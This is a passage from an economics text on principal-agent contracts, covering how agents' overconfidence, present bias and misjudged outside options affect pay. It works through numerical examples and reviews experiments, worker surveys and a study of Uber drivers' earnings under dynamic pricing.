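In the running example, where a success is worth 100, suppose the principal can order an effort of 0.5, which costs the agent 25, and his outside option is worth nothing. He would do the job for a flat payment of 25. But he thinks the project has a 62.5 per cent chance of success, when the true chance is 50 per cent. She offers him 40 for a success and nothing for a failure. He values this at 25 and accepts, but it costs her only 20 on average, so she gains 5 compared with the flat payment.

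Her profit is now 30, more than the first-best surplus of 25, because he ends up 5 below his outside option.

She can take more from him if she can fine him. He thinks a reward of 220 and a fine of 300 are also worth 25 to him on average, but he would actually pay her 40 on average. Only a limit on fines or his dislike of risk stops her from taking still more, as with the bets on a weak signal of his costs.

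If he is too pessimistic, she can go back to the flat payment, which doesn't depend on the odds. So when she can dictate his effort, his mistakes about the odds never cost her anything.

### When a mistake makes him work harder

If the agent's effort is fixed, his mistake only moves money to the principal. If effort is hidden, his beliefs also affect how hard he works, so the mistake can change the total value the two of them share.

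Suppose the agent's pay cannot go below zero and he misjudges how much his effort matters. An effort of e succeeds with probability e, but he thinks it succeeds with probability ke. Given a bonus of b, he chooses an effort of kb/200. The principal's best bonus is still 50, because his mistake multiplies her profit by k at every bonus.

| k | Effort | Principal | What the agent expects | What he gets | Total |
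|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 18.75 |
| 1.25 | 0.31 | 15.6 | 9.8 | 5.9 | 21.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.38 | 18.75 | 14.1 | 4.7 | 23.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

An agent who overestimates the effectiveness of his effort by a quarter works a quarter harder for the same bonus. The principal gains 3.1. The agent loses only 0.4, because his payoff changes little near his best choice of effort. If he thinks his effort is twice as effective as it is, he works at the first-best level and the principal gets the whole surplus. He no longer earns a rent from the floor under his pay, even though she hasn't cut his bonus.

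The top row shows the opposite mistake. When effort is hidden, an agent who underrates his effort works less, and both he and the principal lose.

The agent might instead overestimate his chance of success by 5.5 percentage points, however hard he works. This doesn't change his effort for a given bonus, but it makes the job look better. If his outside option is worth 9, he would normally refuse any bonus below 60. Now he accepts 50, because he thinks the job is worth 9 when it is really worth 6.25. He loses 2.75, but the principal gains only 0.5 because the agent works less hard for the smaller bonus.

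### Overconfidence and risk

De la Rosa (2007), in *Overconfidence and Moral Hazard*, studies both mistakes with a risk-averse agent. The principal and the agent know that they disagree, and neither persuades the other. This is plausible, since a principal who knows that most people overrate themselves can disregard an applicant's opinion of himself, and he can disregard hers because she is judging him by the average applicant.

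The agent either works (e = 1) or shirks (e = 0), and the project succeeds with probability q + ve. He believes that the probability is q̃ + ṽe. If working costs him c in utility, he works when

ṽ[u(s₁) − u(s₀)] ≥ c,

where s₁ is his pay after a success and s₀ his pay after a failure. An agent who overrates his effort has a higher ṽ, so a smaller gap in pay is enough to make him work. De la Rosa calls this the incentive effect. The wager effect pushes the other way. An agent who overrates his chances puts too high a value on pay for success, so the principal can hire him more cheaply by moving pay from failure to success, which widens the gap.

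For example, suppose a project is worth 80 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds a quarter of the time if the agent shirks and half the time if he works. His utility is the square root of his pay, working costs him 1 unit of utility, and his outside option is worth 5. With accurate beliefs he needs 64 for a success and 16 for a failure. That averages 40, which is all the project produces, so the principal only breaks even. An agent who overrates what his work does is cheaper:

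| Chance of success he expects if he works | Pay for success | Pay for failure | Principal's profit | Agent's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (correct) | 64 | 16 | 0 | 5 |
| 7/12 | 52.6 | 18.1 | 4.7 | 4.75 |
| 3/4 | 51.8 | 5.8 | 11.2 | 3.8 |

In the middle row, the incentive effect dominates. The agent needs a smaller gap in pay, so he bears less risk. This would save the principal about 1.8 even if she gave him his full outside option. She gains the other 2.9 because he accepts less than his outside option.

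The wager effect dominates in the bottom row. The principal exposes the agent to much more risk than she needs to, because he hardly expects to fail. She would have to pay 41.8 on average to compensate him properly for that contract, but she pays only 28.8.

De la Rosa concludes that if a single principal makes the offer, even slight overconfidence about the value of effort hurts the agent. This assumes that he judges his outside option correctly. If he overrates himself in every job, he will also demand more from this one. The result also implies that the principal prefers the most overconfident of equally able applicants, but if applicants have the same opinion of themselves, she prefers the ablest, who is also the least overconfident.

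### If principals compete for him

The obvious reply is that other principals would notice such a cheap agent and bid for him. In de la Rosa's model, competition between principals with the same beliefs drives their expected profits to zero. In the example, his pay then averages 40 whatever he believes, but his beliefs still determine how it is divided between success and failure:

| Chance of success he expects if he works | Pay for success | Pay for failure | Agent's true utility |
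|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (correct) | 64 | 16 | 5 |
| 7/12 | 58.4 | 21.6 | 5.14 |
| 3/4 | 72 | 8 | 4.66 |

When principals compete for the agent, slight overconfidence helps him. He will work for a smaller gap between pay for success and pay for failure, and competition makes the principals pass on to him what they save on risk. An agent who is badly overconfident still loses, although nobody profits from his mistake. He overvalues the risky contract and chooses it over a safer one that would be better for him, so a principal can't attract him by offering the safer one.

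Principals may also disagree with each other. The most optimistic one then usually hires the agent, and she only has to beat the second most optimistic principal's offer. She expects to keep some profit, but she loses money if both of them are too optimistic.

### Agents who mispredict themselves

People can also be wrong about what they will do later. *Behavioral Contract Theory* (Kőszegi, 2014) surveys models of such errors and defines exploitative contracts as those designed wholly or mainly to take advantage of the agent's mistakes. In most of these models, the agent is a customer and the principal is a firm.

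One common mistake involves present bias. A person with present bias gives an immediate cost its full weight but multiplies everything later by a factor β below 1. When he looks ahead, he weighs two future dates almost equally. If he is naive, he doesn't expect his priorities to change when the time comes to act.

Suppose the agent in the running example has a β of ½, and his bonus arrives some time after the work. When he signs, the work and the bonus are both in the future, so he plans to work at b/200. When the time comes to work, the bonus counts for only half as much, so he works at b/400.

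The principal offers the agent a bonus of 200 and charges him 100 for the job. He plans to work at an effort of 1, which would earn the bonus for certain and cost him 100, so he expects to break even and accepts. In fact he works at 0.5. He earns the bonus half the time, spends 25 on effort and pays the 100 fee, which leaves him 25 below his outside option on average. She gets 50 in output and the 100 fee, and pays an average of 100 in bonuses, so her profit is 50, twice the first-best surplus.

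An agent who knew he was impatient might want the same bonus, because it offsets his impatience and helps him keep to a sensible plan, so that he works at the first-best level. He would pay only 75 for the job, which leaves him with zero and the principal with 25. The principal exploits an agent who doesn't know his own weakness by charging him an extra 25 in the fee.

If his pay cannot go below zero, she cannot charge the fee. Her best bonus is again 50, but because he is impatient, he works at only 0.125, and she earns 6.25 instead of 12.5.

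Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier's *Contract Design and Self-Control* (2004) applies this kind of reasoning to firms and their customers. A gym can charge a high membership fee and little or nothing per visit, because members expect to go more often than they do. A credit card company charges little for the card and a lot for borrowing, because customers expect to borrow less than they do. Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler's *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents* (2006) considers a principal who can't tell how naive each agent is and offers a menu of contracts. The more naive agents choose contracts that exploit them, while those who foresee that they will change their minds choose contracts that commit them to a plan.

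Competition helps a naive agent a lot in the example. If rival principals bid the fee down from 100 to 50, the principal earns nothing and the agent gets the whole surplus of 25. The rivals would in fact raise the bonus to 250, because the agent overvalues it, but that costs him only about 1.6. Competition protects him because he compares the fees, even though he misjudges how much work he will do.

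### Truck drivers who expect to drive further

Hoffman and Burks (2020), in *Worker overconfidence*, followed a large sample of truck drivers for two years and compared their expected productivity each week with their actual productivity. According to Quartz's *companies benefit when their workers are cocky*, a report on the working paper, 895 drivers estimated how many miles they would drive.

The drivers systematically overpredicted their productivity and kept doing so even though they saw their results every week. Other things equal, drivers who expected to be more productive were less likely to quit. That makes sense if they overrated what they could do in this job more than what they could do elsewhere.

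To measure the effects of overconfidence, Hoffman and Burks estimated a model in which drivers learn about their own productivity but start with biased beliefs and update them imperfectly. They find that overconfidence moderately lowers drivers' welfare and substantially raises the firm's profits. These effects come from the estimated model, not from a comparison between firms with overconfident and realistic drivers, so they depend on how well the model explains why drivers stay.

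When fewer drivers quit, the firm spends less on recruitment and training, as Quartz points out. Some of its extra profit is therefore a real saving rather than a loss to the drivers. The extra output from an agent who works harder because he overrates his effort is a similar gain.

### Judging other jobs by one's own

An agent who understands his job perfectly can still accept too little because he underestimates his alternatives. Suppose his best alternative is worth 15 but he thinks it is worth 9. If the principal can charge for the job, she asks for 16 instead of 10. She gains the 6 that he loses, and his effort stays the same.

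When pay has a floor, the agent's mistake also lowers the combined payoff. If his alternative is worth 16 but he thinks it is worth 9, the principal offers a bonus of 60 instead of 80. He loses 7 and she gains 4, so the total falls by 3.

*Worker Beliefs About Outside Options* (Jäger, Roth and colleagues, 2024) measured such mistakes using questions added to a representative German household survey in 2019. Employed people imagined losing their job and having three months to find another in the same occupation, then said whether the new job would pay more, less or the same. About 40 per cent expected exactly the same pay.

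The researchers compared the answers with official records of how colleagues fared when they left the same firm and found another job after a period of unemployment. If leavers from one firm did 10 per cent better than leavers from another, workers at the first firm expected to do only about 1 per cent better than workers at the second. A second benchmark, which predicted each worker's pay elsewhere from many characteristics, gave almost the same result.

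Workers' beliefs about pay elsewhere stay too close to their current pay, which Jäger and colleagues call anchoring. It harms workers most at low-paying firms. Workers at a firm about a quarter of the way up the pay ranking underestimated their outside option by about 10 percentage points.

In a 2022 online experiment, the researchers told about half of 2,468 full-time private-sector workers what similar workers earned on average. Workers who had underestimated that figure by 10 per cent raised their estimate of their own outside option by about 5 percentage points, compared with the control group. A 10-point rise in that estimate made workers 2.6 points more likely to say they would quit, from a base of about 23 per cent, and 4 points more likely to say they would ask for a raise. Workers stated these intentions at the end of a survey, and the experiment did not track what they did afterwards.

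In an earlier draft, Jäger, Roth, Roussille and Schoefer (2021) estimated that 13 per cent of jobs would not be viable at current wages if workers had correct beliefs about pay elsewhere. The abstract and conclusion of the published version no longer give a share. A job can pay less than the alternative and still be worth keeping, because workers value other things about it. On average, they put the total benefit of their job over the next best one at 14 per cent of salary. A job is not viable when the worker underestimates pay elsewhere by more than the benefit they see in staying.

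The condition "at current wages" matters. In the running example, where the first-best surplus is 25, suppose the agent thinks his alternative is worth 15 and pays 10 for the job. If it is really worth 22 and he learns this, he will leave unless the principal cuts the fee to 3, which she would rather do than lose him. If it is worth 30, no fee can keep him and he should work elsewhere. The 13 per cent includes both cases, so it doesn't show how many workers are in the wrong job and how many are merely underpaid.

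### Why competition may not correct it

Competition only helps an agent who looks at what competitors offer, and a worker who thinks all employers pay about the same has little reason to look. Jäger and colleagues build this into a model. Some workers can find out other firms' wages for free, while the rest have to pay a search cost c. A worker of the second kind believes that the best wage elsewhere is

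γ × his own wage + (1 − γ) × the actual best wage,

so he sees only a fraction 1 − γ of the difference. He stays put unless that fraction is larger than c. His employer can therefore pay him less than the best wage by as much as

c/(1 − γ).

If searching for another job costs the agent 1 per cent of the best wage available, and he sees only a tenth of the difference between that wage and his pay, the principal can underpay him by 10 per cent before a search seems worthwhile to him.

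Informed workers limit this, because they leave any firm that underpays. In an example from Jäger and colleagues, half the workers are informed, and searching costs the others 10 per cent of the competitive wage. According to the model's equations, a firm that cuts pay and loses its informed half gains only if the cut is more than about 17 per cent. If uninformed workers accurately judge the gap between their pay and the competitive wage, they too will leave after a cut of more than 10 per cent, so every firm pays the competitive wage. If they see only half of that gap, they will accept a cut of up to 20 per cent, so some firms pay low wages and keep only uninformed workers.

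Other recent evidence suggests that German workers know more than this. Caldwell, Haegele and Heining (2024), in *Firm Pay and Worker Search*, asked more than 10,000 full-time workers what particular firms would pay them. Only about a fifth expected the same pay at all three of the large employers they were asked about. Across 30 such employers, the pay differences workers expected had a correlation of 0.42 with those in official records.

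The revised version, *Why Workers Stay* (2025), finds that most workers would not move to another firm they could name, even for a substantial raise. It estimates the cost of switching at 7 to 18 per cent of annual pay, compared with 40 per cent in the 2024 version. If workers stay mainly because they are attached to their firm, telling them what other firms pay will not lead many of them to leave.

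The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. The correlation of 0.42 is across firms, after combining many workers' answers, so individual mistakes partly cancel out. Large employers' pay is also probably better known than most. A worker can know that one famous company pays more than another and still have little idea what he would earn if he lost his own job.

Their estimates do not fit together in the simple model, though. If moving costs a worker 7 per cent of the best wage and he sees only a tenth of any difference in pay, then under the formula his employer could underpay him by 70 per cent. Workers would surely notice a difference that large, so anchoring this strong can't hold for every difference.

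## How much do principals take in experiments and in practice?

In the standard model, a principal who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer and charge for the job leaves the agent nothing beyond his outside option. People who play the principal in experiments usually leave the agent much more. They design his pay to motivate him, but they also share what he produces with him.

### Principals who could have sold the job

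In *Efficient Contracting and Fair Play in a Simple Principal-Agent Experiment* (Anderhub, Gächter and Königstein, 2002), principals could combine a share of the returns with a fixed wage, which could be negative. A principal could therefore have sold the agent the job for a fee and kept almost the whole surplus. Principals recognised and responded to the incentive problem, and agents mostly chose the effort that paid them best. But an earlier version with the same title (Anderhub, Gächter and Königstein, 1999) reports that most offers aimed at a fair division of the surplus, and that agents refused contracts they found unfair. Agents also repaid good treatment with somewhat more effort than the incentives alone would explain, so a greedy principal risked losing some effort even if the agent signed.

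Karakostas, Sonntag and Zizzo (2015) gave principals a choice between sharing revenue, promising a bonus and simply trusting the agent. A large majority chose revenue sharing, which was the most efficient contract and also a fair one.

### The fair-offer rule

Keser and Willinger (2000), in *Principals' principles when agents' actions are hidden*, found that agents tended to maximise their expected profit, while principals departed systematically from the theory. Principals paid at least as much for a good result as for a bad one, did not expose the agent to a loss, and did not let him earn more than they did. Keser and Willinger turned this into a "fair-offer" theory, which predicts that the principal will insure the agent against losses and leave him at most half of the net surplus. They tested the theory in a second paper in 2007.

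The agent's guaranteed rent comes from the insurance, since half is only a maximum. The insurance works like a rule that pay can't fall below zero, except that the minimum is his cost of effort.

In the running example, where a success is worth 100 and effort e costs the agent 100e², the principal would have to pay him 100e² even after a failure. She also needs a bonus of 200e to make him work that hard. On average he then gets 200e² after his costs, and she gets 100e − 300e²:

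| Effort | Pay after a failure | Extra pay for success | Principal | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 20 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.17 | 2.8 | 33 | 8.3 | 5.6 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 40 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 60 | 3 | 18 |

Her best choice is the second row, where both of them do worse than with an ordinary floor of zero, which gave her 12.5 and him 6.25. Insuring him raises what she must pay for effort, so she asks for less of it.

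The two parts of the rule also conflict when the work is hard. Above an effort of 0.2, which is below the first-best level of 0.5, any contract that protects the agent from losses gives him more than half of the surplus, so no contract can satisfy both parts. The fair-offer rule should therefore predict worst where effort is costly compared with what it adds, because there the principal has to leave the agent exposed to losses, give him more than half of the surplus or accept less effort.

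### What hiding the effort does to the split

Hoppe and Schmitz (2018), in *Hidden Action and Outcome Contractibility*, compared hidden effort with verifiable effort directly. They paired 754 students at the University of Cologne, one as principal and one as agent, and each pair played once. If the pair agreed on a contract, the project brought in 14 units, each worth about one euro. Working cost the agent 4 units and gave the project a five in six chance of bringing in 26 instead. If the pair failed to agree, each got 5. A contract could not leave either of them with a loss.

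The predicted split depends heavily on the bargaining rules here. The principal and the agent could take turns making offers, starting with the principal, and each extra round reduced the money by 1 per cent. Under these rules, theory predicts a nearly equal split, about 10 each if the agent works. If the principal could have made a single final offer, she could have got him to work by paying him 10 for a good result and 4 for a bad one, which would have left him with 5 on average and her with 15.

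Some pairs could make pay depend on the result. In the others, only the principal saw the result, so the agent's pay had to be fixed. Some pairs could also send each other messages.

| Effort | Pay can depend on the result | Messages | Agent works | Principal's average | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | Yes | No | 81% | 9.8 | 8.8 |
| Hidden | Yes | No | 61% | 9.1 | 8.3 |
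| Verifiable | Yes | Yes | 87% | 9.8 | 9.3 |
| Hidden | Yes | Yes | 81% | 9.5 | 9.4 |
| Verifiable | No | No | 70% | 10.7 | 7.2 |
| Hidden | No | No | 6% | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Verifiable | No | Yes | 65% | 9.9 | 7.6 |
| Hidden | No | Yes | 40% | 8.2 | 8.2 |

In the first four rows the split is close to equal, whether or not the principal can verify effort. Agents responded to incentives much as the theory predicts. In the second row, 32 of the 43 signed contracts gave the agent a reason to work, and 27 of those 32 agents did, compared with 1 of the other 11. Messages helped because agents could point out that working was in their own interest, which reassured principals who doubted that the agents had noticed this.

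With fixed pay and no messages, the principal earned about 4 less when she could not verify the agent's effort, while the agent was no worse off. When she could verify it, the usual contract for high effort paid him 12, which left him with 8 after his costs. She kept 12 on average, but only 2 if the project went badly. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that she wanted a premium for bearing all the risk. If so, part of what looks like extraction is compensation for that risk.

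The last row is the hardest for the standard theory to explain. No contract could reward these agents for working, but 40 per cent of them worked anyway, even though it cost them 4 each. In about two-thirds of those cases, the agent had promised to work. When the wage was 14, eight out of nine agents worked. Messages also led pairs to agree on higher wages. A principal who can rely on a promise has a reason to pay for it, so both earned more because the agent was honest.

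Only 22 of the 377 pairs ended without a contract. But either side could make a counter-offer, so an agent who disliked the terms rarely needed to walk away.

### Why refusals limit what she takes

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. The proposal is like a principal's take-it-or-leave-it offer, except that the responder does no work. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount.

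In *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (2004), Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen combined 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40 per cent of the money on average, and responders refused 16 per cent of the offers. A proposer who asks for 60 per cent and gets it 84 per cent of the time earns about half the money on average.

An agent who would refuse an insulting offer has, in effect, a better outside option. In the running example, suppose that each unit by which the principal comes out ahead of the agent bothers him as much as losing half a unit. If she asks 25 for the job, he refuses. He will pay at most 18.75, which leaves him 6.25 and puts her 12.5 ahead. Her lead then bothers him exactly as much as the 6.25 pleases him. An agent with no such feelings and an outside option worth 6.25 would also pay at most 18.75.

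Unlike a real job offer, this outside option grows with what the principal stands to gain. If the job were worth ten times as much, the agent would hold out for 62.5. It doesn't help him, though, when a pay floor already gives him a decent share. The best bonus, 50, leaves him 6.25 and the principal 12.5, and he accepts despite the gap.

A principal may share the surplus even if she doesn't care about fairness. Suppose some agents would refuse a fee of 25 but accept 18.75, and she can't tell which ones. A fee of 25 earns her 25 from each agent who accepts and nothing from the rest, while a fee of 18.75 earns her 18.75 from everyone. The lower fee earns her more if over a quarter of agents would refuse the higher one. Agents who would have accepted 25 then also keep 6.25, because she can't tell them apart from those who would have refused.

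In an earlier experiment on agents with private information, Hoppe and Schmitz found that principals' own concern for fairness explained little of their offers, but that principals anticipated the agents' concern for it. If that holds generally, the principal's fear of a refusal protects the agent, and this protection should weaken wherever refusing becomes harder.

People seem less willing to refuse low offers when a lot of money is at stake. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Steffen Andersen, Seda Ertaç, Uri Gneezy and colleagues ran the game in northeast India with sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees. Their instructions encouraged proposers to make low offers, because earlier studies had too few to measure how often people refuse them. Responders were less likely to refuse the same percentage of a larger sum, and at the highest stakes they hardly ever refused. So the 62.5 in the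 example above is probably too high. People will give up some money to refuse an insulting offer, but the amount does not rise in proportion to the stakes. A worker who needs the job to live on is closer to the 20,000-rupee responder than to a student refusing a few euros.

Repetition helps the agent because better offers later can make up for the one he refuses. If he turns down an offer worth 6 and the principal raises it to 9 from then on, he recovers his loss after two rounds. *Fair Offers in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship with Hidden Actions* reports that agents in the laboratory did this, refusing unequal offers early on to get better ones later. Principals offered more than the theory predicts, and more to a partner they would meet again than to a stranger. A single agent can only do this if his refusal matters to the principal, and it may not when she has thousands of other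 agents.

### Uber's share of the fare

Uber makes its drivers many take-it-or-leave-it offers a day, and can change the terms from one trip to the next. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) examined what happened in Britain when the company began doing so. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit organisation that represents gig workers, and 258 drivers who had used data-protection law to get their records from Uber. The records cover more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

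Uber originally based fares on time and distance and took a commission of 20 per cent, later 25 per cent. If it charged the passenger more, the driver's pay rose in proportion. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, and by that summer it had extended it to the rest of the country. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary separately, and the driver does not see the fare.

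| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's cut, mean | 25% | 25% | none |
| Uber's cut, median | 25% | 29% | 4 points |
| What Uber keeps per hour on trips, after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 | +38% |
| Driver's pay per hour, including waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Driver's pay per hour, excluding waiting | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

(The last two rows compare the year before dynamic pricing with the year after, adjusted for inflation but before fuel, insurance and other costs. The first three use records from before February 2022 as the baseline, because for the following year the data do not show what passengers paid.)

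The University of Oxford (2025) announced the study by reporting that Uber's commission had risen from about 25 to 29 per cent, which are medians. As Uber had maintained, the mean did not change, because the company now takes more than half of the fare on some trips and loses money on others.

Even so, the company can keep more money at the same average percentage if it takes a higher percentage of larger fares. Suppose it takes 10 per cent of a £10 fare and 40 per cent of a £30 fare. Its average cut is 25 per cent, but it keeps £13 of the £40, compared with £10 under a flat 25 per cent commission. Binns and colleagues found this pattern in the records. The more the passenger paid per minute, the larger Uber's cut and the less the driver earned per minute.

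The 38 per cent increase needs careful interpretation because the earlier period includes the pandemic, prices rose quickly between the two periods, and Binns and colleagues do not say that they adjusted for inflation. Uber also pays its other costs out of what it keeps, so this amount is not profit.

Uber rejected the findings, with a spokesperson saying in the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline* that the company did not recognise the figures. TaxiPoint, a trade publication, quoted the company as saying that its British drivers had taken home more than £1 billion between January and March 2025. That is about £10,000 for each of its roughly 100,000 drivers, but we can't calculate their hourly pay without knowing how long they worked.

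### Why drivers earned less per hour

More waiting seems to account for most of the fall in drivers' hourly pay. Before dynamic pricing, hourly pay including waiting time was 60 per cent of hourly pay excluding waiting time, which suggests that drivers spent about 60 per cent of their time on the app carrying passengers or driving to collect them. In the year after, the figure was about 53 per cent. If it had stayed at 60 per cent, hourly pay including waiting time would have fallen by 3 per cent instead of 14.

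Uber doesn't pay drivers for time spent waiting, so having more drivers on the road speeds up pick-ups at almost no cost to the company. The drivers bear the cost of waiting. A principal who had to pay for that time would have a reason to limit it.

Dynamic pricing may not have caused the extra waiting. Binns and colleagues say they cannot isolate its effect from changes in demand, traffic, the number of drivers or the way drivers responded. The number of drivers is especially hard to account for because, if trips pay well, more people sign up and each driver waits longer, until an hour on the app is worth no more than an hour of other work. Hourly earnings could therefore fall because drivers' alternatives got worse or because more people joined, even if the company took the same cut. Comparing cities that switched earlier with those that switched later would help, but Uber has not published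 the dates.

Following the same drivers over time removes part of the problem. Among the 114 with records throughout the two years, average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07, and 93 earned less. Binns and colleagues describe this drop as larger than the one in the whole sample, but on their own figures it is smaller, 8 per cent against 14, unless they adjusted only one comparison for inflation. The sample may also overrepresent unhappy drivers, since people with a grievance are more likely to ask for their data, although the drivers in it were similar in age and sex to other drivers.

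Binns and colleagues also argue that pay became unpredictable, so drivers could no longer rely on what they had learned. They trained a statistical model on one year's trips and used it to predict pay in another. A model trained on 2022 failed completely to predict pay in 2023. But in their results, a model trained on 2019 explained 83 per cent of the variation in pay in 2024, and one trained on 2017 explained 79 per cent in 2023. If dynamic pricing had made the old patterns useless, those models should have failed too. The format of Uber's records changed in February 2022, which may be why the model trained on that year predicts so badly. Models trained on 2023 predicted pay in 2024 well, so an experienced driver could at least learn the new terms.

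A principal who sets pay trip by trip could go further and offer each driver only as much as that driver will accept. Drivers would then gain less and less from their private knowledge of their costs. Uber's chief executive told investors that the company was focused on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", partly on the basis of drivers' behaviour. There is little sign in the records that willing drivers got worse offers as a result. Drivers whose pay held up or rose tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered than those whose pay fell. One would expect the reverse if the company paid less to drivers who rarely refuse, but the difference was small, and drivers may accept more when the offers are good.
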